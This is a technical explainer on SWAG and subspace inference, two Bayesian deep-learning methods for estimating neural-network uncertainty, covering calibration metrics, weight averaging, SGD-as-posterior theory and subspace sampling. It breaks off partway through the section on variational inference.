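# SWAG and subspace inference: two methods by Pavel Izmailov and colleagues for estimating a neural network's uncertainty

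## Background: uncertain weights, calibration and weight averaging

SWAG and subspace inference are two methods for estimating how uncertain a neural network's predictions are. A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable parameters, called weights, and training normally ends with a single value for each. Both methods instead use the many weight settings that a network passes through late in training, and combine the predictions of a family of related networks. *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (Maddox, Garipov and colleagues, 2019) introduced SWAG, short for SWA-Gaussian, and *Subspace Inference for Bayesian Deep Learning* (Izmailov, Maddox and colleagues, 2019) introduced subspace inference.

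Wesley Maddox, Timur Garipov and Pavel Izmailov contributed equally to SWAG, and the same three and Polina Kirichenko contributed equally to subspace inference. Dmitry Vetrov and Andrew Gordon Wilson co-authored both papers. On his web page, Izmailov describes himself as an assistant professor at New York University and a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, and lists his main interests as reinforcement learning, reasoning, AI for science and AI alignment.

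### What a single network leaves out

Take a network that classifies images. For an input $x$ it computes one score per class, called a logit, and a function called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities $p(y|x,\theta)$, where $\theta$ stands for all the weights together. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) trains the network: it measures the loss on a small random batch of examples, shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. The learning rate sets the size of the shift, and one pass over the training data is an epoch. The usual loss is the negative log-likelihood (NLL), the average of minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true answer:

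$$\mathrm{NLL} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(y_i|x_i,\theta)$$

A lower negative log-likelihood is better. With natural logarithms, it is 0.01 when the model assigns the true class a probability of 0.99, 0.69 when the probability is 0.5, and 4.6 when it is 0.01.

Training produces a single setting of the weights, $\hat\theta$. The network's output probabilities describe how that one function spreads its predictions over the classes, but not how different the predictions would be under another setting that fits the training data just as well. A modern network has a great many such settings. Wilson and Izmailov (2020) argue in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* that choosing only one of the models consistent with the observations discards the uncertainty that should appear wherever those models disagree about a new input. The most uncertainty is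 discarded far from the training data, where the models disagree most.

The probabilities are also often too high. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) compared LeNet, a five-layer design from 1998, with a 110-layer residual network on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. LeNet's average confidence (the probability on its top class) closely matched its accuracy. The residual network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. Their explanation is that once a large network classifies almost every training example correctly, it can lower the training NLL further only by pushing the probabilities closer to 1. In one of their training runs, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the network was overfitting to NLL, so its accuracy improved as its probabilities got worse.

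Wilson and Izmailov instead argue that the fundamental cause of overconfidence is neglecting uncertainty about the weights. This is compatible with the explanation that training inflates confidence, because it concerns uncertainty that a single network cannot express. Neither explanation implies that every architecture is overconfident. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, points to later work in which recent image models, especially those without convolutions, were among the best calibrated.

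### Averaging over the posterior

Bayesian inference replaces the single setting with a probability distribution over settings. It starts from a prior $p(\theta)$, a distribution over weights chosen before seeing the data. For neural networks this is usually a broad Gaussian centred on zero, which corresponds to the familiar penalty on large weights known as weight decay. The likelihood $p(\mathcal{D}|\theta)$ is the probability of the training data $\mathcal{D}$ under given weights. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, the distribution over weights given the data:

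$$p(\theta|\mathcal{D}) = \frac{p(\mathcal{D}|\theta)\,p(\theta)}{\int p(\mathcal{D}|\theta')\,p(\theta')\,d\theta'}$$

To predict, one averages the predictions of all settings, each weighted by its posterior probability. This is Bayesian model averaging. In practice one draws $S$ settings from the posterior and takes a plain mean:

$$p(y|x,\mathcal{D}) = \int p(y|x,\theta)\,p(\theta|\mathcal{D})\,d\theta \;\approx\; \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} p(y|x,\theta_s), \qquad \theta_s \sim p(\theta|\mathcal{D})$$

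The draws count equally in the average because more probable settings are already drawn more often. Ordinary training is the special case in which all the posterior probability is at $\hat\theta$. This simplification introduces little error if the true posterior is sharply peaked there.

If two sampled networks classify the same image, and one gives the true class a probability of 0.99 while the other gives it 0.41, the average probability is 0.70. Its NLL is 0.36, compared with 0.01 and 0.89 for the separate networks, whose mean is 0.45. The average prediction always scores at least as well as the mean of the separate scores, because minus the logarithm is a convex function. It need not beat the better network, and here it does far worse. But nobody knows in advance which network will be right on a given image, and a probability of 0.70 at least reflects the disagreement between two plausible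 networks.

Sampling from the posterior is difficult because the integral in the denominator of Bayes' rule runs over every weight at once and has no closed formula. The largest network in the subspace inference paper has 36 million weights. Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that move through weight space and visit each region in proportion to its posterior probability, avoids computing the denominator but is slow. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) ran the most faithful version they could, full-batch Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, on a 20-layer residual network and other small models. A single sample can take tens of thousands of training epochs, and they spread the computation over 512 of Google's TPU chips. They presented the method as a scientific tool and did not suggest deploying it. Even this sampler reaches the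 exact posterior only in the limit of an infinitely long run.

Wilson and Izmailov argue that approximation is more feasible than it sounds because the goal is a good predictive average. Two weight settings that compute nearly the same function are redundant in that average, however probable both are. An approximation can therefore be crude over most of weight space and still predict well, provided it includes good networks that disagree with one another.

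### Measuring whether the probabilities are right

A classifier is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80 of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 should be correct. Calibration is separate from accuracy. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which tested 15 language models on 200 questions, found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated.

A reliability diagram groups predictions into bins by confidence and plots each bin's accuracy against its confidence. A calibrated classifier follows the diagonal. Maddox and colleagues use 20 bins and plot confidence minus accuracy instead, so a calibrated network lies along zero and points above zero indicate overconfidence.

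The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, with each of the $M$ bins weighted by its share of the $n$ predictions:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

A bin with mean confidence 0.90 and accuracy 0.80 has a gap of 0.10, and if it holds half the predictions, it adds 0.05 to the total. A recent study illustrates the whole calculation. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open conjectures in geometric analysis that it rated itself at least 50% likely to settle, and then attempt them. After an audit, 87 problems remained.

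| Stated chance of success | Problems | Mean stated chance | Share solved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 0.048 | 0.477 |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 0.053 | 0.568 |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 0.176 | 0.548 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 0.375 | 0.450 |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0.000 | 0.900 |

Weighting each gap by its number of problems gives an ECE of 0.513. The model's mean forecast was 0.617, and its success rate was 0.103. The model wrote these probabilities as text, so they are not softmax outputs. It also chose the problems itself, so the result doesn't cover forecasts below 0.5. Overconfidence in stated probabilities seems to be general, though it depends on difficulty. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), a preregistered study, found that models were overconfident on average, more so on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest.

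A model can have a low ECE and still predict poorly. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) gives an example with ten pictures: seven of cats, two of dogs and one of a toad. A model that answers "cat" every time with confidence 0.7 has an ECE of exactly 0 without looking at any picture. A model that puts 0.95 on the right animal every time has a worse ECE, 0.05. But its NLL is better, at 0.05 compared with 0.80 for the constant model, even if the constant model divides the remaining probability correctly between dogs and toads.

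NLL reflects the difference because it is a proper scoring rule, which *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) defines as a score whose expected value is best only when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. ECE is not a proper scoring rule, and its value also depends on the number and placement of the bins. Small samples distort it further, since a bin that holds one prediction at 0.7 shows a gap of 0.3 or 0.7 whatever the true probability. A very high ECE is still a reliable sign of trouble, as *JUCAL* (2026) notes, but a comparison between methods needs to report NLL and accuracy as well.

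### The rival methods

Several methods that gave better probabilities with less computation existed before 2019, and later sections compare them with SWAG and subspace inference. Many networks are trained with dropout, which randomly switches off units. Monte Carlo (MC) dropout keeps dropout active at prediction time and averages several passes. The Laplace approximation places a Gaussian around the trained weights and derives its covariance from the inverse of the loss's curvature at that point. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics adds Gaussian noise to the SGD updates and shrinks the learning rate towards zero, so that the weights it visits approximate draws from the posterior. A deep ensemble averages the predicted probabilities of several networks trained separately from different random starts. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues presented deep ensembles as an alternative to Bayesian methods,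 but Wilson and Izmailov consider them a good form of approximate Bayesian model averaging, since separate starts lead to networks that differ in their predictions.

Temperature scaling divides every logit by one number, chosen to minimize the NLL on held-out data, and doesn't change the weights. For the 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, Guo and colleagues used it to cut the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3% with no change in accuracy. This result weakens the case for a distribution over weights if calibration is the only reason for using one. But temperature scaling gives two inputs with the same logits the same confidence, even if other plausible networks make similar predictions for one input and different predictions for the other. The number is also fitted to the held-out data, which may differ from the data the network receives in use.

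### Stochastic weight averaging

SWAG and subspace inference both begin from stochastic weight averaging (SWA), which Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues (2018), in *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization*, devised to improve accuracy. Conventional training lowers the learning rate step by step until the weights settle. SWA starts from a network that has completed all or most of that training, about 75% of the usual epochs in many of their experiments, and then runs SGD on with a high constant learning rate. The steps are now too large for the weights to settle, so they keep moving among good solutions. At the end of each epoch one saves a snapshot, the full set of weights at that moment, and the final network uses the mean of the $T$ snapshots:

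$$\theta_{\mathrm{SWA}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\theta_i$$

The method only keeps a running average of the weights, so it needs memory for one extra copy of them and almost no extra computation. A cyclical learning rate also works, with a snapshot taken at the low point of each cycle. A constant rate usually worked best between the largest and smallest values of the conventional schedule. Batch normalization layers rescale signals by means and standard deviations collected during training. Networks with these layers need one more pass over the training data to compute those statistics for the averaged weights.

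The 2018 paper gives a geometric explanation for why the mean of several mediocre networks can be a good one. Plots of the loss show SGD moving around the edge of a broad region of good weights without reaching its middle. Draws from a Gaussian in many dimensions behave similarly, with nearly all of them in a thin shell at some distance from the centre and only their mean inside it. The Gaussian picture rests on a theory of SGD whose assumptions Maddox and colleagues later found not to hold for deep networks, so it is better to treat it as an intuition. The effect itself was large in one CIFAR-100 run with a fixed learning rate throughout, where the individual snapshots had an accuracy of about 65% and their average reached 81.7%. The gain over properly finished conventional training is smaller. Ten epochs of SWA with a cyclical rate raised the accuracy of a standard 50-layer network on ImageNet,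 a large photograph collection, from 76.15% to 76.97%.

SWA also approximates an ensemble of its snapshots. If each snapshot is written as $\theta_{\mathrm{SWA}}+\Delta_i$, the deviations $\Delta_i$ sum to zero. Expanding the predictions around the mean then cancels the first-order terms, so the average of the networks' predictions differs from the prediction of the averaged network only by terms of order $\Delta^2$. One network can thus approximate many with the computation of one. If the snapshots lie close together, averaging their predictions adds almost nothing to SWA, so any method that samples networks around $\theta_{\mathrm{SWA}}$ depends on how widely, and in which directions, it spreads them. SWA keeps only the mean of the snapshots and discards their spread. SWAG turns that spread into a covariance, and subspace inference uses it to choose directions to explore.

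## SWAG step by step: fitting a Gaussian to the training path and sampling from it

SWAG treats the snapshots from an SWA run as draws from a Gaussian posterior. It fits a Gaussian to them, with the SWA solution as the mean, and draws new networks from that Gaussian. The fit requires a covariance matrix, which holds the variance of each weight on its diagonal and the covariance of every pair of weights elsewhere. For a network with 36 million weights, the full matrix would have about $1.3\times10^{15}$ entries, so SWAG stores a compressed version.

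### Collecting the statistics

The procedure starts from trained weights $\theta_0$ and continues SGD at a constant learning rate. At regular intervals, usually once per epoch, it takes a snapshot $\theta_n$ and updates a running mean of the weights and a running mean of their squares:

$$\bar\theta \leftarrow \frac{n\bar\theta+\theta_n}{n+1}, \qquad \overline{\theta^2} \leftarrow \frac{n\,\overline{\theta^2}+\theta_n^2}{n+1}$$

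The squares apply to each weight separately. The denominator is $n+1$ because both averages include the starting weights. The algorithm then appends the deviation $\theta_n-\bar\theta$ as a column of a matrix $\hat D$. Once $\hat D$ has $K$ columns, each new deviation replaces the oldest.

SWAG measures these deviations from the running mean because the final mean isn't known until the run ends. The substitution makes little difference in a long run. With 140 snapshots and $K=20$, every stored deviation is measured from a mean of more than 120 weight settings.

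At the end, the running mean is $\theta_{\mathrm{SWA}}$, and the two averages give a variance for each weight:

$$\Sigma_{\mathrm{diag}} = \mathrm{diag}\bigl(\overline{\theta^2}-\theta_{\mathrm{SWA}}^2\bigr)$$

SWAG-Diagonal stops here and samples from $\mathcal N(\theta_{\mathrm{SWA}},\Sigma_{\mathrm{diag}})$. It needs only two stored vectors, but it varies every weight independently, even if the snapshots show two weights always moving together. Full SWAG adds the stored deviations:

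$$\theta \sim \mathcal N\!\left(\theta_{\mathrm{SWA}},\ \tfrac12\Bigl(\Sigma_{\mathrm{diag}}+\frac{\hat D\hat D^\top}{K-1}\Bigr)\right)$$

The factor ½ is there because both terms include the variance of every weight, so their sum would count it twice. Halving the sum also halves the covariances between weights, which appear only in the second term. If the two terms gave exactly the same variances, every correlation between weights would be half its value in the snapshots.

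Nobody has to build the matrix to sample from it. With $z_1$ a vector of $d$ independent standard normal numbers, one per weight, and $z_2$ a vector of $K$ more, a draw is

$$\tilde\theta = \theta_{\mathrm{SWA}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\,\Sigma_{\mathrm{diag}}^{1/2}z_1+\frac{1}{\sqrt{2(K-1)}}\,\hat D z_2$$

The last term is a random mixture of the stored deviations. On its own, it would confine the samples to a $K$-dimensional subspace of weight space, but the diagonal term lets them fall outside it. For each of $S$ samples, SWAG recomputes the batch-normalization statistics and runs the network on the new input. It then averages the $S$ sets of probabilities to get the prediction.

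### A two-weight example

Take a network with two weights that starts at (1.0, 2.0), takes two snapshots and uses $K=2$.

| | Weights | Running mean | Running mean square | Stored deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (1.0, 2.0) | (1.0, 2.0) | (1.000, 4.000) | none |
| Snapshot 1 | (1.2, 1.6) | (1.1, 1.8) | (1.220, 3.280) | (0.1, −0.2) |
| Snapshot 2 | (0.8, 2.4) | (1.0, 2.0) | (1.027, 4.107) | (−0.2, 0.4) |

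The mean is (1.0, 2.0), and subtracting its square from the last mean square gives diagonal variances of 0.0267 and 0.1067. Since $K-1=1$, the covariance is

$$\frac12\left(\begin{bmatrix}0.0267&0\\0&0.1067\end{bmatrix}+\begin{bmatrix}0.05&-0.10\\-0.10&0.20\end{bmatrix}\right)=\begin{bmatrix}0.038&-0.05\\-0.05&0.153\end{bmatrix}$$

The three weight settings lie exactly on a line, so their correlation is −1, while the fitted Gaussian has a correlation of −0.65. In a draw with $z_1=(0.5, 1.0)$ and $z_2=(1,-1)$, the deviations move the sample from the mean along the line to (1.21, 1.58), and the diagonal term then moves it off the line to (1.27, 1.81). SGD never visited any point off that line, so including the diagonal term means assuming that nearby points are plausible too.

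Implementations differ slightly. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025), for instance, measures deviations from the mean of only the last few snapshots. In the example, this would raise the first weight's variance in the second matrix from 0.05 to 0.08. The choice of centre has a large effect here because there are so few snapshots.

### Choosing the settings

The learning rate matters most because it determines how far the snapshots spread and therefore how uncertain the final predictions are. Maddox and colleagues mostly reused the rates from SWA, which was designed to improve accuracy. An example command in their released code trains VGG-16, a 16-layer image network, with an initial rate of 0.05 and an averaging rate of 0.01. On ImageNet they used an averaging rate of 0.001.

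"A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning", which introduced SWAG, recommends choosing the learning rate by negative log-likelihood (NLL) on held-out data. It also claims that SWAG, unlike temperature scaling, needs no validation set. That is true for a user who reuses SWA's settings and accepts the resulting spread, but a user who wants the right amount of uncertainty needs held-out data for either method.

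Multiplying the covariance by a constant after training also changes the spread and takes less compute. Maddox and colleagues tried several constants on a wide 28-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-100. Values below 1 gave a better NLL, with 0.5 and 0.25 the best, and 0.5 did better over several repetitions. That agrees with the double-counting argument, but they tested only one network, and its learning rate could have happened to produce too much spread. *Bayesian Generative Adversarial Networks via Gaussian Approximation for Tabular Data Synthesis* (2026) treats the constant as adjustable, with 0.5 as the default, which seems sensible given this evidence.

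Maddox and colleagues used $K = 20$ in all their image classification experiments. They tested this choice on a 56-layer residual network, increasing the rank by one per epoch from epoch 161 until it reached 140. Averages of 30 draws reached the accuracy of SWA even at low rank. But SWA reaches that accuracy without any covariance, so the test provides little evidence about how many deviations are needed for good probabilities.

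The evidence on the number of draws is more useful because it includes NLL. On the wide residual network, SWAG matched SWA's NLL with about 3 draws, and its accuracy stabilized at about 30, the number used in most of the experiments. The sampling error from $S$ draws shrinks only as $1/\sqrt S$, so going from 30 draws to 120 would halve it but take four times the computation.

The batch-normalization statistics must be recomputed for each sampled network, because the stored ones describe one particular network's activations and a sampled network produces different ones. Skipping this step made the NLL significantly worse in two separately trained wide residual networks.

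How often to take snapshots depends on the problem. Maddox and colleagues trained image networks on the CIFAR datasets for 300 epochs and took one snapshot per epoch after epoch 160. On ImageNet, they started from published weights, trained for 10 more epochs and took four snapshots per epoch. For language models built from LSTMs, an older recurrent design, they updated the mean after every batch, which greatly improved the results.

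SWAG can also fail outright on very small datasets. *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation* (2026) reports 50 runs at each of several training-set sizes, and counts a run as failed if the loss stops being a number or the run yields fewer than two snapshots. With 30 training examples, between 58% and 88% of runs succeeded, depending on the dataset. With 200, at least 94% did. At small sizes, even successful runs varied widely, because the result depended on the starting weights and the path SGD took. With so few examples, the gradients are also weak and noisy, so the weights drift and the fitted variance is too large. Some widening is correct, because the true posterior is also broader when data are scarce, but SWAG doesn't ensure that the amount is right.

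### Memory and computation

SWAG stores $K+2$ vectors as long as the network's weight vector: the mean, the mean square and the $K$ deviations. With $K=20$ and 36 million weights at 32 bits each, this is

$$22\times 36{,}000{,}000\times 4\ \text{bytes}\approx 3.2\ \text{GB}$$

compared with 0.14 GB for the network alone and 0.29 GB for SWAG-Diagonal. The vectors can stay in ordinary memory, off the GPU. The requirement grows in proportion to the number of weights, so it becomes a serious obstacle for very large models unless SWAG covers only some of the weights. *Bayesian Fine-tuning in Projected Subspaces* (2026) applies it to $r^2$ trainable numbers per adapted matrix. If $r$ is 16, for example, each matrix has 256 such numbers, and 22 vectors of them take about 23 kB.

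SWAG adds almost no computation to the SWA training run but much more to prediction, because 30 draws require 30 forward passes for every input. Each draw also needs its own batch-normalization refresh, though only once if the sampled networks are saved. On ImageNet, Maddox and colleagues used a random 10% of the training data for each refresh. A deep ensemble of five networks needs five training runs but only five passes per input. Maddox and colleagues therefore recommend SWAG where training time is limited and predictions are not urgent or can run in parallel, as in some medical imaging.

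### Why SGD might sample from the posterior

Nothing so far guarantees that the Gaussian resembles the posterior. The snapshots spread out because SGD computes gradients on random batches, while the posterior is spread out because the data don't fully determine the weights. The case for SWAG depends on how closely the two spreads match.

The theoretical argument comes from Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*. They assume that

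- the gradient noise is Gaussian;
- its covariance $C$ is the same everywhere near the solution and has full rank, meaning that there is noise in every direction;
- the steps are small enough to treat SGD as a continuous process;
- the loss near the solution is a quadratic bowl that curves upwards in every direction.

Write $A$ for the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes the bowl's curvature, $\eta$ for the learning rate and $B$ for the batch size. SGD then settles into a Gaussian whose covariance $\Sigma$ satisfies

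$$\Sigma A + A\Sigma = \frac{\eta}{B}\,C$$

The equation is easiest to read along a single direction with curvature $\lambda$ and noise variance $c$, assuming $A$ and $C$ share their main directions. The variance of SGD and the variance of the posterior for $N$ training examples are

$$\sigma^2_{\mathrm{SGD}}=\frac{\eta c}{2B\lambda}, \qquad \sigma^2_{\mathrm{post}}=\frac{1}{N\lambda}$$

If $c$ is the same in every direction, both variances are proportional to $1/\lambda$, and one learning rate makes them equal. If $c$ varies, no single rate can match every direction. Mandt and colleagues show that the best compromise for $d$ weights is

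$$\eta^*=\frac{2B}{N}\,\frac{d}{\mathrm{tr}(C)}$$

where the trace $\mathrm{tr}(C)$ is the sum of the noise variances. Replacing the single rate by a matrix proportional to $C^{-1}$ would give the exact posterior under the same assumptions, but that matrix is too large for a deep network. Momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, changes only the size of the Gaussian and leaves its shape alone.

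Maddox and colleagues illustrate the favourable case with the function $(x+y)^2+0.05(x-y)^2$, which is 20 times as curved in one direction as in the other. With equal noise in both directions, SGD settles into the correct Gaussian, whose variance is 20 times larger in the flatter direction.

### Tests on deep networks

Maddox and colleagues tested the assumptions on image networks and found that they fail. They calculated $\eta^*$ for VGG-16 and a 164-layer residual network, and the lowest values were between 1 and 3. Learning rates are usually 0.1 or 0.01, so the prediction was too large by a factor of about ten. They think this is probably because a network with far more weights than it needs has no gradient noise in many directions, which makes $d$ in the formula too big.

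The theory also evidently doesn't predict the right width for the Gaussian in practice. The formula would imply that SWAG is much too narrow at ordinary learning rates, since the variance grows in proportion to the rate, but shrinking the Gaussian improved the NLL in the test of covariance scales.

The assumption that the loss is a quadratic bowl also fails. At the end of training, the eigenvalues of the residual network's Hessian, which are the curvatures along its main directions, ranged from −272 to 3580, but the theory requires all of them to be positive. A negative eigenvalue means that the loss curves downwards in that direction, so no Gaussian can have the inverse Hessian as its covariance. The noise assumption got partial support, because the trace of $C$ was nearly constant during the constant-rate phase, though a constant sum doesn't show that the individual entries were constant.

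The evidence for SWAG therefore comes from direct measurement. Maddox and colleagues computed the main directions of the SWAG covariance for the 164-layer network on CIFAR-100, moved the weights away from $\theta_{\mathrm{SWA}}$ along each, and plotted the training loss with its weight-decay penalty. This loss is the negative log posterior density, up to scale and a constant, so a wide valley in the plot means that the posterior is broad in that direction. The valleys were wider in directions where SWAG had more variance. The loss contours also aligned well with the SWAG Gaussian in the plane of the top two directions and in the plane of the next two. Other networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 gave similar plots.

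The best reason to store the deviations is that SWAG-Diagonal had almost no variance along these directions. It has the same total variance as the snapshots but spreads it over millions of independent weights, so any one direction that combines many weights gets a tiny share.

The plots cover only directions that SGD had already explored. Maddox and colleagues warn that SWAG probably underestimates the variance along random directions, because the snapshots occupy a small subspace and a random direction barely overlaps with it. Some of that missing variance would not alter any prediction, but moving the weights in a direction where the training loss is flat can still change the predictions on unfamiliar inputs.

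### Later measurements of variance and curvature

Feng and Tu (2020), in *How neural networks find generalizable solutions*, found the reverse of the relation in the SWAG plots. They trained a small network on MNIST handwritten digits and followed the 2,500 weights between its two hidden layers for ten epochs. Along each principal direction of this path, they measured the width $F$ of the loss valley, the distance over which the loss stays within a factor of $e$ of its minimum. The variance of the weights along a direction fell roughly as $F^{-4}$, so SGD moved least where the valley was widest. In a posterior, the variance grows with the width. *Stochastic Gradient Descent and Anomaly of Variance-flatness Relation in Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) calls the result an anomaly because a physical system in equilibrium would also fluctuate most in its flattest directions.

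Feng and Tu attribute the inverse relation to the gradient noise, which is weaker in flat directions. *Correlated Noise in Epoch-Based Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Kühn and Rosenow, 2023) cites several studies in which the noise covariance was roughly proportional to the Hessian. If $c\propto\lambda$, the curvature cancels in the formula above, and SGD has the same variance in every direction. This differs from the posterior but doesn't produce an inverse relation. For linear networks, *Weight fluctuations in (deep) linear neural networks* (2023) finds unequal fluctuations even with a single layer, except when data are very abundant.

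Kühn and Rosenow trace the remaining effect to the way SGD draws its batches. Each epoch uses every example once, so at fixed weights the noise over a whole epoch sums to zero, and later batches partly undo the random push of earlier ones. In steep directions the weights forget each push too quickly for this to matter. In flat ones it suppresses the variance, which becomes proportional to the curvature. With momentum $\beta$ and $M$ batches per epoch, the crossover is at

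$$\lambda_{\mathrm{cross}}=\frac{3(1-\beta)}{\eta M}$$

They checked this on a version of LeNet with 137,000 weights, over 20 epochs along the 5,000 most curved directions. The variance was about the same in all directions above the crossover. Below it, the variance rose with the curvature to the power 1.08, close to the predicted 1.

They also object to Feng and Tu's method. Principal directions computed from a short path in many dimensions show unequal variances even when the true variances are equal, as Kühn and Rosenow demonstrated with simulated data. In one layer of LeNet, the exponent was 1.54 along principal directions and 1.02 along the directions of the Hessian. Feng and Tu's $F^{-4}$ corresponds to an exponent of about 2, so this effect explains some of the steepness of their relation but doesn't reverse its sign.

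These results contradict the idea that SGD's noise samples from the posterior. It is less clear whether they contradict the SWAG plots, because the conditions differ. Kühn and Rosenow used a learning rate of 0.0007, which puts the crossover at a curvature of 0.43. With a learning rate of 0.01 and everything else unchanged, the crossover would be at 0.03, and many more directions would have equal variance. SWAG also takes its snapshots over a much longer period, 140 epochs in the CIFAR experiments.

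The length matters because the weights drift as well as fluctuate. Feng and Tu set aside the direction with the most variance because the weights moved steadily along it, and Kühn and Rosenow subtracted the average movement before taking measurements. They caution that the drift changes over more than 20 epochs and may raise the variance in flat directions above their prediction. That could explain why the SWAG plots show the largest variance in the widest valleys.

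SWAG doesn't remove drift in the weights, so drift counts as uncertainty. Suppose a weight moves at a constant speed through all 140 snapshots. The last 20 then lie far to one side of the running mean, and the stored deviations give that weight about 2.7 times the actual variance of its snapshots. Real drift is less regular, but the calculation shows that the width of the Gaussian depends on the length of the run. The width also depends on the learning rate and batch size, while the posterior depends on none of these. The loss plots support SWAG's choice of directions better than they support its width, so the width needs a check against held-out NLL.

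## Subspace inference step by step: Bayesian inference along a few directions

SWAG takes both the directions and the width of its Gaussian from the path of SGD. Subspace inference takes only the directions from that path, and uses the training data to decide how far the weights can plausibly move along each. Izmailov and colleagues divide the method into three steps:

1. Choose a trained solution $\hat\theta$ and $k$ directions in weight space, which become the columns of a matrix $P$. The method considers only networks with weights $\theta=\hat\theta+Pz=\hat\theta+z_1v_1+\dots+z_kv_k$.
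2. Infer the posterior over the coordinates, $p(z|\mathcal D)\propto p(\mathcal D|\hat\theta+Pz)\,p(z)$.
3. Draw several values of $z$, convert each into a full set of weights, and average the networks' predictions.

Izmailov and colleagues used five coordinates for a network with 36 million weights. Having so few dimensions makes slow but accurate samplers practical. With Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, for example, the expected number of likelihood evaluations per accepted sample grows as the number of dimensions to the power 5/4.

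The result is a different model from the full network, because almost no weight settings lie in the subspace. A change of coordinates would be reversible, with one value of $z$ for every weight setting. Izmailov and colleagues illustrate the difference with a round Gaussian over two numbers $x$ and $y$. Requiring that $x-y=c$ restricts the points to a line, which has no area and therefore has zero probability under the original Gaussian. No change-of-variables formula can convert the Gaussian's density into a density on the line, so the subspace model needs its own prior. Even a perfect sampler for $z$ gives no information about uncertainty in the directions that $P$ leaves out.

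### Three subspaces

The simplest choice is a random subspace, which uses $k$ random vectors of length 1 around the SWA solution.

The PCA subspace is also centred on the SWA solution. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which the last 20 snapshots of the SWA run vary most, and these span the subspace. Directions with more spread get longer vectors, so a standard Gaussian prior on $z$ allows more movement along them, which means the shape of SGD's path still affects inference through the prior. Izmailov and colleagues cite evidence that these directions match those in which the loss is steepest, and so expect movement along them to change what the network computes. The SWAG loss plots are harder to reconcile with this, because the valleys were widest along the directions with the most variance.

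The curve subspace is a plane that contains two separately trained networks and a curved path between them along which the loss stays low. Its centre is halfway between the two networks. From there, one direction points to one of the networks and the other to the midpoint of the path.

Izmailov and colleagues compared all three on CIFAR-100 with PreResNet-164, the 164-layer residual network from the SWAG tests:

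| Subspace | Cost of construction | NLL | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | almost nothing | 0.6858 | 80.17% |
| PCA | minutes, given the snapshots | 0.6652 | 80.54% |
| Curve | about three training runs | 0.6493 | 81.55% |

The table in the paper lists ten dimensions for the random and PCA subspaces, but the text says five. For the network with 36 million weights, the PCA step took four minutes on a laptop, while training took about eight hours on a GPU.

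The ranking fits the idea that a better subspace contains more varied networks, but the differences are small compared with the gain from SWA. Izmailov and colleagues give an NLL of 0.946 for ordinary SGD in their slides, and the paper gives 0.737 for SWA alone. About three quarters of the improvement from SGD to the PCA subspace therefore comes from the SWA solution at its centre. The curve subspace beats the PCA subspace by 0.016, with a standard deviation of 0.01 over three runs. Three training runs would also be enough to train a deep ensemble of three networks, which the paper doesn't include in the comparison.

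A small regression problem shows more clearly how the choice of directions affects uncertainty. The training inputs lay in three separate intervals, so predictions should become less certain outside them. In a random subspace, the uncertainty barely grew away from the data. It grew in the PCA subspace and adapted most in the curve subspace.

### Finding the posterior over the coordinates

Elliptical slice sampling, which Murray, Adams and MacKay (2010), in *Elliptical slice sampling*, introduced for models with Gaussian priors, moves from the current point $z$ to a new one as follows:

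1. Draw a second point $\nu$ from the prior. The points $z\cos\varphi+\nu\sin\varphi$ form an ellipse through both.
2. Draw a random number $u$ between 0 and 1, and set a threshold at the current log-likelihood plus $\log u$.
3. Pick a random angle $\varphi$ and compute the log-likelihood there. If it is above the threshold, move to that point.
4. Otherwise, cut the ellipse at the failed angle, keep the arc that contains the current point, pick a new angle on it and test again.

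The user doesn't need to set a step size, because the arc shrinks until a candidate is accepted. The sampler also needs no gradients, but each candidate requires a pass through the whole training set. If the posterior is much narrower than the prior, most points on the ellipse are rejected and the chain moves in short steps. The method also depends on a Gaussian prior. *Adaptive Generalized Elliptical Slice Sampling* (2026) relaxes this restriction by adapting the ellipse to the problem.

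Variational inference replaces sampling with fitting. One chooses a simple family of distributions, here a Gaussian with a separate mean and variance for each coordinate, and adjusts them by gradient steps to maximize

$$\mathbb E_{q(z)}[\log p(\mathcal D|z)]-\mathrm{KL}\bigl(q(z)\,\|\,p(z)\bigr)$$

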